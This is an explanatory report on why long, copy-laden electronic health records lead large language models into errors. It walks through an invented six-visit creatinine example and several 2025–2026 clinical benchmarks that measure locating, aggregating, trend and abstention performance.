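# Why long patient records lead large language models into error

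## What a long patient record contains and how a language model reads it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions, diagnoses and reports. A longitudinal record is one that spans many visits or admissions, often over years. Clinicians read these records to learn a patient's history, but they have little time to do so. An emergency physician who takes three new patients an hour has twenty minutes for each (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, *Call me Dr Ishmael*, 2024), including the examination, tests and treatment. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), general practitioners needed a median of seven minutes to read ten simulated consultations, while a standard UK appointment lasts ten minutes.

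Hospitals have therefore begun to let staff ask questions about a record using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) names three such tools: Stanford's ChatEHR, Penn Medicine's Chart Hero and Duke's Scout. Some of these tools' errors come from the models, but others have much to do with the records, which were not written as single documents even though they look like long ones.

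### The parts of a record

Part of the record is structured data. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) trained prediction models on the structured records of 2.5 million patients. It represents each entry as a time, a code from a fixed medical vocabulary, and sometimes a value. Blood tests, diagnoses, drug orders, procedures and visits all fit this form. The average patient in the study had 1,364 entries, 237 of them distinct.

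The rest is mostly free text: admission histories, daily progress notes, discharge summaries, consultants' opinions, nursing notes and brief notes on phone calls. Shemtob and colleagues note that in general practice, codes hold only a small proportion of the information. Free text is usually the only place where a doctor explains why she stopped a drug or what she suspected and ruled out. Radiology reports are also free text, though the software often files them with the results. The file may also include letters from other hospitals, though some may never have arrived.

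A patient record is organized by date and author, but its reader usually wants to know about a particular problem. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) traces this organization to the paper chart. The software imitates that chart, so every encounter needs a new document and every author writes a separate one. Information about one patient's kidneys may therefore be scattered across hundreds of notes. In the paper's data, a telephone note added 42 new words on average, so a reader would have to open about a dozen of them to collect 500.

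### How long records are

Patterson and colleagues counted the notes in patients' records at 730,968 emergency visits to one American health system. In 2006, when the electronic record system was new, the median patient had 5 notes and 1,735 words on file. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and at almost one visit in five the patient's notes were longer than *Moby-Dick*. The count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports and records from other organisations, so the full records were longer.

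Steinkamp and colleagues found a much smaller figure in 104 million notes at Penn Medicine, a median of 4,285 words per patient. The two counts differ partly because the Penn figure covers six years and includes every patient once, even those with a single visit, whereas the emergency figure counts frequent visitors again at each visit. The Penn mean was 16,826 words, about four times the median, and the longest record ran to 6.6 million. Very long records are a minority, but they tend to belong to the sickest patients, whose history matters most.

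The newest figures are from Stanford. Cahoon and colleagues sampled 1,000 patients at random and found 435,797 notes, an average of about 436 per patient, totaling 1.57 billion characters.

### Copied-forward text

Much of that bulk is repetition. Clinicians carry text from earlier notes into later ones, whether or not it is still true, and this is called copied-forward text. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as duplicated if it was part of any ten-word run that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, and it approached 60% in the largest records. The true share is probably higher, since the method misses anything a clinician reworded.

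Cahoon and colleagues used the record system's logs to see which templates and earlier notes supplied text for each new note, and also searched for repeated passages. They could remove 47.3% of the text as templated or copied, about 220,000 tokens per patient (a token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than a word). The two studies used different methods in different hospital systems, and both found a share of around half.

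Clinicians have a sensible reason to copy. Few colleagues will read back through 300 notes, so a fact stays visible only if somebody carries it into the latest one. But a sentence may appear in forty notes because it is true and important or only because nobody deleted it, and neither a human nor a machine reader can tell which from the repetition alone.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined how copying affects accuracy. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes by resident doctors in one intensive care unit with drug administration records, radiology reports and signed orders, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. Most (320) were omissions of things that had happened, 143 were descriptions that didn't match what was done, and 58 were statements that had become false since someone wrote them. For example, one note reported that a patient's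 oxygen measure had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, when the measure had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug. Only these outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). The study used one unit and one reviewer, so the exact error rate may differ elsewhere. But it is plausible that copying leaves outdated statements in notes, because clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted forgetting to update text they had copied.

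AI is now changing what patient records contain. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied-forward text in emergency notes drafted by AI scribes, which turn the conversation with the patient into a note. The study did not check whether the notes were accurate. AI-written text may also cause problems of its own. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted AI-written summaries into the records of 300 hospital admissions and had other models write up the hospital stay. When the summaries filled half the record, the accuracy rating of the main model, Gemma-4-26B (2026), was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied human text. This effect is modest, about half the run-to-run variation in a single summary, but the output of all seven models tested was slightly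 less similar to the clinicians' own text.

In their second, more worrying experiment, they added to a note one tentative diagnosis that the record did not support. When the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, it appeared in 24.6% of Gemma's write-ups, nearly always still as a possibility. The usual quality scores did not change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 had carried over into the write-ups, and five of the seven seemed likely to cause needless tests or a change in care. Liu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and not the leading commercial ones.

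### Contradictions, missing dates and missing events

Many of the contradictions in a medical record belong there. Clinicians disagree, two tests of the same thing give different results, and a better diagnosis replaces the first. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (2026) argues that software should therefore keep conflicting entries and mark the old ones as superseded, because merging them into a single version destroys the evidence of who thought what and when.

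Notes also conflict with the structured data. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 8,042 items from 105 intensive-care notes against the hospital's tables. The tables did not support 2,195 of the items (27%), and in discharge summaries the share was 42%. These figures include items missing from the tables, so they are not error rates for the notes. Still, a model may give a different answer depending on whether it reads the notes or the tables.

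The timing of events in a record can also be hard to work out. A reader can turn "postoperative day 3" into a date only by knowing when the surgery was, which may be recorded elsewhere in the note or in another note. Notes also mix events from years ago with current ones and the team's plans. The checking software that Kwon and colleagues built uses a language model to sort each item into past, active or planned before it looks anything up. When they removed this step, with Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) as the model, precision fell from 72% to 63%. A note's time stamp can also mislead. *From Sentiment to Signal* points out that text a program reads at 16:00 may describe an assessment made at 09:00. Neighbouring entries can be minutes or years apart. For most patients in the data of Wornow and colleagues, the standard deviation of the gaps between events was between four months and three years.

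Finally, some events never get into the record. *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting* compared a Dutch hospital's drug lists with what 64 patients were taking and found 96 discrepancies, affecting 37 of the patients. Of these discrepancies, 60% were drugs that the patient took but the hospital had not recorded, such as an inhaler from the general practitioner, and 24% were drugs listed unnecessarily. However well a model reads, it cannot recover a drug that was never recorded. If asked about one, it should abstain, which means answering that the record does not contain the information.

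### How the record reaches the model

The size of a record in tokens depends on how it is written. The median emergency chart of 2022 had 98,308 tokens, about 1.7 per word. Structured data can use tokens even less efficiently. Kaul, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records*, found that a single medical code written out as text typically takes 8 to 20 tokens. At that rate, the 1,364 entries of the average patient in *Context Clues* would need between 11,000 and 27,000 tokens, without any dates or results.

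A model's context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that it can take in at once. In 2024, Patterson and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo's limit as 128,000 tokens, while a quarter of the 2022 charts exceeded 279,000. That constraint has mostly gone. *The million token models*, from aicentral, reports that by early 2026 five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists the same size for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 500,000 for several earlier models such as Opus 4.8, and 200,000 for any model it does not name. The Stanford figures imply an average record of roughly 465,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window. The records in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) were much shorter, at 1,420 to 26,739 tokens.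 Researchers have separately tested whether models make good use of everything that fits.

The simplest way to supply a record is full context, in which the model gets the whole available record together with the question. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) used a list of notes in date order, up to 128,000 tokens. Cahoon and colleagues put an identifier and a date on each note. If a history was too long for Gemini 2.5 Pro's million-token window, they supplied it in batches, along with the answers so far for the model to revise. Full context leaves nothing out, but processing the whole record costs money with every question. Cahoon and colleagues estimated that removing copied and templated text would save between $0.17 and $2.20 per question at September 2026 prices, depending on the model.

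Retrieval takes less computation than reading the whole record, because software selects the passages that seem relevant to the question and the model reads only those. The answer then depends on what the software selects. A search for "creatinine" will find creatinine values but can easily miss the sentence that explains them. In newer versions, the model searches the record itself, using tools that fetch entries by date or value. Kwon and colleagues tested this with four models and classified 100 errors from each. For every model, the most common error was to stop searching and draw a conclusion before it had enough evidence.

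Others first turn the record into a timeline or summary. A timeline lists events by date, often grouped by problem. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, HARVEST, which places a patient's problems on a timeline and links each to the notes that mention it. The paper's own system produces a summary. For patients with heart failure, medical experts listed what a doctor needs to know, a model extracted those items from selected notes, and a second step turned them into prose with references to the sources. A timeline or summary spares the next reader most of the repetition, but anyone who reads only the result won't see what the first pass missed.

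### One patient, six visits

An invented patient illustrates what a model has to do with a long record. A clinic measures her creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys work less well, at each of six visits. At visit 2, after the blood test, her doctor starts her on ibuprofen, a painkiller that can harm the kidneys.

| Visit | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Ibuprofen in that visit's note |
|---|---|---|
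| 1 | 0.9 | No mention |
| 2 | 1.0 | Started |
| 3 | 1.7 | Stopped because of kidney injury |
| 4 | 1.4 | No mention |
| 5 | 1.3 | Still on a copied medication list |
| 6 | 1.3 | No mention |

The medication list at visit 5 is an ordinary mistake. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* reports that many record systems let clinicians pull the medication list into a note. Clinicians can then copy it into later notes.

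**Locating** means finding one stated fact, such as her creatinine at visit 3, which was 1.7. The answer is in one place, so the model only needs to find it.

**Aggregating** means combining facts from several visits, for example by counting or finding a maximum. To count the visits at which her creatinine was above 1.2, the model needs every value. The correct answer is four (visits 3, 4, 5 and 6). If retrieval returns only three passages, the model will probably count too few, and if a later note repeats the 1.7 in copied text, it may count the same test twice.

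**Phase comparison** sets one period of illness or treatment against another, such as this patient's kidney function on and off ibuprofen. Her creatinine was 0.9 and 1.0 before the drug, 1.7 on it, and 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3 afterwards, so her kidneys got worse on ibuprofen and partly recovered without it. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing when each phase began and ended. Anyone who takes the copied list at face value will think she was on ibuprofen until visit 5. The values on the drug would then be 1.7, 1.4 and 1.3, and her kidneys would wrongly seem to improve while she took it, even though every number is correct.

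**Summarising change** means stating how a symptom, result or treatment developed over time. A good summary for this patient would be that her creatinine was normal, rose to 1.7 after she started ibuprofen, fell once her doctor stopped it, and has settled at 1.3, above where it began. None of the six notes contains this summary, so the model has to find the values, choose the turning points, and connect the rise with the reason given at visit 3.

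The same patient's record can illustrate two types of error, hallucination and inaccuracy. A normal kidney scan mentioned in a summary would be a hallucination, because nothing in the record supports it. "Creatinine peaked at 1.4" would be an inaccuracy, because it contradicts the record. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Shemtob and colleagues describe a summary in which GPT-4 (tested in late 2023 and early 2024) attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. The reviewer labelled this a hallucination, but it also contradicts the reason in the record. It makes sense to count both types of error as unsupported claims.

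A temporal error assigns a true fact to the wrong time or visit, or puts events in the wrong order. An example is writing "She takes ibuprofen" at visit 6 when the drug was on her list at visit 5 but she no longer takes it. This error is hard to catch because a checker who looks for a source will find the visit 5 list.

An omission is clinically important information that is in the record but missing from the output. Suppose that at visit 6 a model summarizes kidney function as "creatinine 1.3, stable". This is true of the last two visits, but a doctor who reads only this line will probably take 1.3 for the patient's usual level, when it is more than 40% above the patient's first result. The doctor will have no reason to ask whether the damage is permanent, and won't learn that the patient took ibuprofen before the injury. If the doctor then looks at the copied medication list, they may well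 renew the ibuprofen even though it was stopped. *CancelRx implementation* cites a 2012 study in which pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the drugs that prescribers had discontinued.

A reviewer who checked "creatinine 1.3, stable" against the record word by word would find no hallucination, inaccuracy or temporal error. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what happened at visit 3 and judge that it still matters at visit 6.

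## Benchmarks with known answers for locating, aggregating and tracking facts

Anyone can work out the right answers for the patient with six creatinine results by hand and check a model's replies against them. A benchmark does the same for a larger, fixed set of questions whose answers the researchers already know. This is difficult with long patient records because real notes contradict each other and leave things out, so when a model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. In 2026 several groups avoided this problem by starting with structured data or a simulation, computing the answers from it, and having a language model write much of the remaining text.

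### How ClinTraceBench works

*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) began with 400 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, with 100 patients for each of four diseases (diabetes, hypertension, chronic kidney disease and coronary artery disease). All had at least two admissions more than a week apart. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned each patient's data, visit by visit, into one long conversation between patient and clinician. Fixed templates supplied the dates, test values, codes and drug names. Fifteen conversations failed the automatic checks, leaving 385. The median patient has ten visits.

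A program then computed the answer to each of 6,271 questions from the original data. The authors checked 370 questions themselves and agreed with the computed answer on 366, so the answer key is probably sound.

They tested GPT-4o-mini (2024), DeepSeek-V3 in its 3.1 version (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). Each model answered every question with eight different versions of the patient's history:

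- no history at all
- the last visit only
- full context, here the whole conversation
- retrieval of the five visits closest in meaning to the question
- a structured timeline, which is a table of the data for each visit
- a 500-token summary written by DeepSeek-V3
- Mem0, a memory system that stores short facts taken from the record and later fetches the ones that seem relevant
- A-Mem, a similar system that stores short notes

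Across all tasks combined, full context did best with every model (63 to 71% correct), and retrieval came close (60 to 70%). The timeline scored 58 to 60%, the memory systems 51 to 56% and the summary 46 to 50%.

### Scores with the whole record

These totals hide large differences between operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with full context.

| What the model has to do | Questions | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
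|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a lab value on a given date | 1,500 | 78 | 81 | 81 | 84 |
| Recall a treatment (four options) | 400 | 87 | 94 | 97 | 95 |
| Say whether the doctor linked a finding to a diagnosis | 600 | 93 | 94 | 87 | 89 |
| Classify a trend over two to five visits | 889 | 26 | 38 | 35 | 47 |
| Say how a lab value changed after a treatment | 134 | 27 | 44 | 46 | 47 |
| Compare two patients | 700 | 50 | 54 | 51 | 52 |
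| List the earlier findings behind a later diagnosis | 53 | 28 | 23 | 19 | 25 |
| Say whether the record contradicts itself | 495 | 90 | 86 | 85 | 84 |
| Abstain when the fact is missing | 1,500 | 70 | 70 | 91 | 75 |

The tasks in the first three rows each require one fact from one place, and the models mostly found it. Scores fell steeply on the next four, which require facts from several visits or from two patients. The task closest to a phase comparison is to identify what changed after a treatment, such as whether a lab value rose, fell or stayed similar. It cannot show whether the treatment caused the change, because the dataset omits the other drugs the patient was taking.

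The rows are not on the same scale, though, because some are much easier to guess than others. Nearly all the contradiction questions contain a contradiction, so always answering "yes" would be right 92% of the time, which beats every model in the table. When the contradiction questions used lab results that had occurred naturally, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 80% with no history to 7% with full context, because it took ordinary differences between results for contradictions. In the comparison of two patients, always giving the commonest answer would score 42%. For change after treatment, the same trick would apparently score about 59%, better than any model with full context. (A constant answer gets 0.247 on the paper's class-balanced measure, and with three possible answers that implies a share of 59%.)

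The trend scores have a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini classified 33% of trends correctly with no history, but only 26% with the whole record. Sonnet improved from 30% to 47%, so the record accounts for only 17 points of its score.

The published scores probably come from a subset of the 6,271 questions. Every trend score in the paper is a multiple of 1/192, and the scores on the other tasks fit similarly reduced counts, such as 324 for lab values. These counts add up to 1,501 questions per model, which is also the total in the paper's breakdown by disease. With 192 questions, Sonnet's 47% is uncertain by about seven points either way. The gap between locating and classifying trends is far larger than that, but many of the differences between models are not.

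A single overall score would obscure most of these differences. Haiku outscored Sonnet overall, 70.6% to 69.8%, and cost a quarter as much to run. Its lead came largely from the abstention questions, while Sonnet scored 12 points higher on trends. A hospital that chose by overall score would get the model that is worse at following a patient over time.

### Whether failed locating explains failed trends

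Locating errors alone probably don't explain the low trend scores. A trend depends on values from at least two visits, so a model that misses one of them may get the trend wrong. The structured timeline allows a rough test of how much this matters, because locating was most accurate there. With the timeline, Sonnet 4.6 located 92% of lab values but classified only 41% of trends correctly.

If each value has a 92% chance of being found and the errors are independent, the chance of finding all of them is 0.92², or 85%, for two visits and 0.92⁵, or 66%, for five. Sonnet should therefore find all the values it needs for 66 to 85% of trends.

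The assumption that errors are independent matters least. Errors probably cluster, since a confusing record is likely to cause several, and clustering raises the chance that a model finds every value for a given trend. Even in the worst case, where no two errors fall on the same trend, the model would find every value for at least 60% of five-visit trends (100% minus five times 8%), still well above 41%.

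A more doubtful assumption is that finding a value is equally easy in both tasks. A locating question names the test and the date, but a trend question may name only the test and a period, so the model has to work out which visits count. If difficulty locating values explained the whole failure, the chance of finding each value would have to fall from 92% to 64% for two-visit trends, but only to 84% for five-visit trends. Only the fall to 64% seems unlikely. A breakdown of trend scores by number of visits would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give one. However, its one printed example asks about the overall change in potassium between two dates, which requires only the first and last values.

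The calculation also assumes that a model missing a value always gets the trend wrong. Such a model will sometimes be right, by luck or because the other values are enough, which makes 41% look even worse.

Comparing the timeline with full context gives better evidence. The timeline raised all four models' locating scores by 8 to 11 points. If difficulty locating facts were what limited trend scores, those should have risen too, but they fell by 4 to 8 points for all four models. Each fall alone is small enough to be chance, but better locating clearly didn't produce better trend scores.

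The marking may explain some of the errors. A correct reply has to give both a direction (increased, decreased or stable) and a magnitude, but Wang and colleagues don't say how small a change must be to count as "stable" or where one magnitude ends and the next begins. The printed example doesn't tell the model either. With full context, Sonnet gave the expected answer for the patient's potassium, "decreased; weak", while Haiku answered "stable; none". Haiku may have found both values and treated the fall as too small to matter, as many doctors would, though Wang and colleagues treat its reply as a failure of reasoning. It's also unclear whether the invented patient's creatinine, which went from 1.4 to 1.3 between visits 4 and 5, should count as decreased or stable.

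The questions about change after treatment support the same conclusion. With full context, Sonnet got 69 to 94% of the large and medium changes right. On small rises and small falls, it scored close to zero with all eight versions of the history. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would also fail on large changes. More likely, Sonnet called small changes "similar" when the answer key didn't.

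The models also had very little room to write out their working before answering. The limit for a trend answer was 60 tokens, and across all tasks the average reply with full context was between 8 and 23 tokens long. A language model often does better on trend questions if it can list the values first.

Some of the failure is probably still real. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) also reports that models can fail at comparisons even where they succeed at locating and arithmetic. Its hardest comparisons involved a threshold, such as finding the first time a vital sign dropped below some value. A model has to track the order of events and apply the inequality in the right direction. Accuracy on aggregation fell when the researchers changed the layout to resemble how people write notes.

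Trouble locating facts is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failed trend questions in ClinTraceBench. The published scores can't show how much of the remaining failure comes from bad reasoning and how much from the unstated cut-offs. A rerun that stated the cut-offs in each question and let the models list the values first would do much to separate the two.

### What summaries and memory systems lose

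In ClinTraceBench, replacing the record with a summary or memory system most clearly reduced the models' ability to locate individual values. The four models located 78 to 84% of lab values when given the whole conversation, but only 35 to 36% with the 500-token summary, 49 to 52% with Mem0 and 42 to 49% with A-Mem.

A patient with ten visits and several tests at each has far more numbers than a 500-token summary can hold, so whoever writes the summary must choose which to include without knowing what will be asked. The memory systems store separate facts and don't keep the values of one test together visit by visit. The model then lacks the series of values it needs to find a maximum or a change.

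Wang and colleagues call this an "aggregation tax" and say it is greatest where several values matter. Their trend scores only partly support that claim. Sonnet dropped from 47% with full context to 34% with the summary, and DeepSeek from 38% to 26%. Haiku lost only three points and GPT-4o-mini gained seven, but models that were already close to guessing had little room to drop. The loss of single values is much clearer and is enough by itself to make a reliable trend impossible.

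Doubling the summary limit to 1,000 tokens for a subset of 20 patients did not fix the problem. Overall accuracy fell for three of the four models, and accuracy on the tasks that combine values stayed between 19 and 30%.

The second loss concerns the link between a finding and its diagnosis. The researchers inserted a sentence into the conversation in which the physician noted that a finding, such as a creatinine of 1.7, was consistent with a particular problem. They built the summary and the memories from the altered text, then asked the models whether the physician had made the link. Using the memory systems, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini recovered it in 1 of 19 cases (5.3%), and Haiku and Sonnet in none. No model recovered it from the summary. What the systems had stored usually included the lab result but not the link.

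With only 19 cases, one success is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, which would still be poor. The weakness lies in how the memories are prepared rather than in the model that answers. Rebuilding the memories with each of the answering models in turn did not improve the result.

For the invented patient, a summary with this fault might report a creatinine of 1.7 at visit 3 and a course of ibuprofen, but omit that the doctor blamed the ibuprofen for the creatinine result. A later reader would have to make the connection again and might miss it.

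In the larger version of this test, the authors added the sentence only after they had built the summary, memories and timeline. All four then scored about 50%, which is what a model gets by always answering "no". This was inevitable because a summary can't contain a sentence added later, but it does show what happens when a tool keeps using a stored summary after new notes arrive.

### Why models abstained more often with only the last visit

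The abstention questions ask for something the conversation never states, such as a potassium value on a date with no potassium result, so the correct reply is always that the information is insufficient. Models gave this reply 88 to 99% of the time when they had only the last visit, and 70 to 91% of the time with full context. The additional records seem to have made them more likely to answer when they should have abstained.

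Much of this results from the task's design, since a model that abstained on everything would score 100%. A model that has seen one visit out of ten has good reason to abstain on almost anything, including questions that could be answered from the full record. Given the last visit alone, the same models located only 12 to 16% of the lab values they were asked for, so a tool that worked this way would rarely be useful, even though it would rarely invent a result.

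The marking program also exaggerated the difference, because it missed some abstentions that the models had phrased in longer or unusual ways. Accepting these raised the average with full context from 76% to 84% and reduced the lead from giving the models only the last visit from 16 points to 9.

Invented values are still a real danger. The program counted 307 replies with full context as failures to abstain. In 36% of them the model stated a specific value that was not in the record, and in 28% it answered only yes or no. Most of the others were abstentions that the program had missed. Excluding those, invented values make up about 54% of the true failures. A full record contains many potassium results in the same format, which may make it easier for a model to produce another one that looks right, though the study didn't test this.

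Locating and abstaining have to be judged together, and by that standard Haiku 4.5 with full context did best of the four models. It located 81% of the values that existed and abstained on 91% of the questions that had no answer.

### Real notes and newer models

ClinTraceBench conversations are much tidier than a hospital record, and the authors say they have not shown that the results carry over to real notes. The conversations are also short. The computing cost figures imply an average of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens per question with full context, compared with roughly 465,000 for the Stanford records described earlier, so great length can't be the reason for the low trend scores. Accuracy was 13 to 14 points lower for the longest quarter of conversations than for the shortest, but the longest conversations also belong to the sickest patients.

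The tasks should be harder with real records and easier for newer models. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5, the successor to Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-4o-mini is more than two years old, so none of these scores shows the most that current models can do. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote most of the conversations it was tested on, which may have helped it a little.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used real notes and somewhat newer models, and found the same weakness in a milder form. The notes came from 68 Stanford patients, with a median of 400 notes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, along with answers based on facts in the earlier notes. Physicians reviewed these question-answer pairs and kept 508. A model's score is the share of the facts in the approved answer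 that its reply contains.

With as many recent notes as would fit, Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) gave 78% of the facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) 73% and GPT-5.4 (2026) 72%. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower on questions that drew on several encounters than on those with a single source, depending on how the notes reached the model. They were also lower on questions about the course of a disease (67%) than on those about imaging (76%). Hallucination was rare, and the record supported 99.2% of the statements in a sample of 50 replies.

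Readers may disagree about whether an answer needed some of the missing facts. When Cahoon and colleagues accepted several valid readings of a question and marked each reply against the most favourable one, the average score rose by 12 points. Other omissions would matter to any reader. One question concerned a patient with a worsening facial rash after a stem cell transplant, and asked about earlier rashes and their treatment. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all left out which treatments had helped and that the patient's chronic rash varied with the dose of ponatinib, a cancer drug. GPT-5.4 did not mention the drug's role at all. This resembles the lost link between finding and diagnosis in ClinTraceBench, except that here the models were reading the notes themselves.

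In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a patient's episodes of pancreatitis in December 2020 and May 2022. It omitted two later admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient had normal levels of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis. A doctor who read that answer would probably think of pancreatitis first if the patient came in with stomach pain again.

Human readers miss things too. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) found that the best of ten models missed roughly half of the relevant findings when summarising a chart, but matched the average of seven physicians at rebuilding a patient's problem list.

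### Comparisons over the wrong period

ClinTraceBench has few questions about phases of treatment. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests these phases more directly, using simulated people instead of hospital patients. Each of the 100 people has one to five years of daily readings such as heart rate and sleep, about two medical examinations a year, and a log of events such as a new diet, an exercise routine or an illness.

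A formula generates each daily reading from the person's usual level, the previous day's value, random noise and the effect of any ongoing events. An event's effect builds up gradually after it starts and fades after it ends. Because the researchers set the size and timing of every effect, they can compute what changed and which event caused the change, as they never could with real records.

Six models answered questions using tools to look up and query the data. They did well on trends, with scores from 71% for GPT-5.2 (2025) to 95% for Gemini 3 Flash (2025). Comparisons were harder, with scores from 32% to 74%. Sonnet 4.6 scored 87% on trends and 43% on comparisons.

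Sonnet 4.6 scored 87% on trend questions in ESL-Bench, but 47% on those in ClinTraceBench. The tasks differ in ways that fit the earlier suspicions. A typical trend question in ESL-Bench is which month had the highest average step count. This has one definite answer, the model doesn't have to decide what "stable" means, and it can query the data before replying. Sonnet 4.6 can evidently handle some kinds of trend when the question is exact and it has a way to calculate the answer.

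GPT-5.2 made a different error on a comparison question, which asked how a person's average resting heart rate in the 14 days before an event compared with the rate during it. The model chose the right event but counted the 14 days back from the date the event ended. Li and colleagues use the example of a jogging routine that runs from day 45 to day 90. The 14 days before it are days 31 to 44, but counting back from the end gives days 76 to 89, when the person was already jogging. Both periods in the comparison would then include jogging, so any benefit would largely disappear from the result.

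This is the same kind of mistake as believing that the invented patient took ibuprofen until visit 5. Li and colleagues say that these errors were systematic among the models with tools and caused a substantial fraction of the failures on harder comparisons. They don't give a count, so it is hard to know how common the error is.

Scores on comparison questions depended heavily on how the model accessed the data. GPT-5.4 (2026) scored 32% with the general tools and 67 to 68% through Theta, a database agent that appears to be the authors' own product. With HippoRAG, a memory system that retrieves passages by similarity, it scored 5 to 18%. A comparison requires all the readings from two exact periods, and a search for similar text won't necessarily return them.

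Nearly every system scored lowest on questions about why something changed, at 15 to 31%. These questions required the model to rank events by their effect on a reading, with about nine events active on an average day. The simulated data are cleaner than any hospital's, with exact start and end dates for everything, and the benchmark's authors regard it as a minimum. A system that picks the wrong period here is unlikely to do better when it has to piece together the start of a treatment from several notes.

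### Missed and misread wording about change

Sometimes a clinician has already written the comparison in the record, as radiologists routinely do when they compare a new image with an old one. The model then only has to read the sentence correctly. *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on this task, using 1,975 sentences from 500 chest X-ray reports that physicians had labelled. The models were Qwen2.5 in two sizes (2024), Llama 3.3 (2024), MedGemma (2025) and MedResearcher-R1 (2025).

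The first task was to recognise sentences that describe a change or compare the image with an earlier one. The models found 85 to 97% of them, while an older method based on word lists found 71%. The second task was to classify each change as improved, worsened or no change. It was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The models scored 80 to 88 for "no change" and 70 to 80 for "worsened". "Worsened" was the weakest category for four of the five models, and it is the most dangerous one for a doctor to miss.

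The smaller Qwen model misjudged 103 sentences in the first task, but on review only 30 of these errors were clearly the model's. In 28 of the 30, it missed a word such as "old", which implies time without mentioning an earlier examination. None of the 30 involved a sentence that explicitly referred to a previous image. In the second task, 27 of 77 errors were clearly the model's. It missed hedged changes (with words like "may") and implicit ones ("residual"), and it sometimes failed to count a new finding as a worsening.

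Most of the other errors came from ambiguous sentences. "Increased opacity" may mean that a shadow on the lung has grown since the last image, or only that the area looks denser than it should. The physicians who labelled the sentences could check the patient's previous report, but the model saw one sentence at a time, so it didn't have the information needed to tell which meaning was intended.

The Qwen model tended to label ambiguous sentences "no change". This is risky if the labels go into a summary, because a possible deterioration would appear there as stability.

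The instructions also had a large effect, even though the first task involved only single sentences. Its prompt included a list of words that signal change, such as "stable" or "again". With eight such words, the Qwen model's F1 score was 92. With four it was 77, lower than the 80 it scored with none. In a preliminary test Gemini 3 Flash did better than Qwen, but the researchers noticed that it often guessed at things the sentence didn't state. Its guesses frequently agreed with the physicians' labels, although nothing in the sentence supported them.

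## Tests of how accuracy changes with the length of the record

Language models tend to make more mistakes on long patient records than on short ones, as they did in ClinTraceBench. But length may not be the cause, because the histories of very sick patients would be hard to follow at any length, and researchers can ask harder questions about long records. If the amount of text causes the errors, a hospital should be able to prevent many of them by shortening the record or using a model that copes better with long text. Neither will help much if long records merely come with harder questions.

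### Short and long records in Finland

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* tested 14 open-weight models on the records of 183 patients screened or treated for breast cancer. A cancer specialist answered up to 21 set questions about each patient, such as the size of the tumour or whether the cancer had spread, and answered them again two months later. The researchers kept only the 1,664 questions that got the same answer both times. The models read the patient's whole record with each question.

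The researchers then divided the questions into four equal groups by record length, from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first and last groups.

| Model | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 96.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 96.6 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (2025) | 96.9 | 91.8 |
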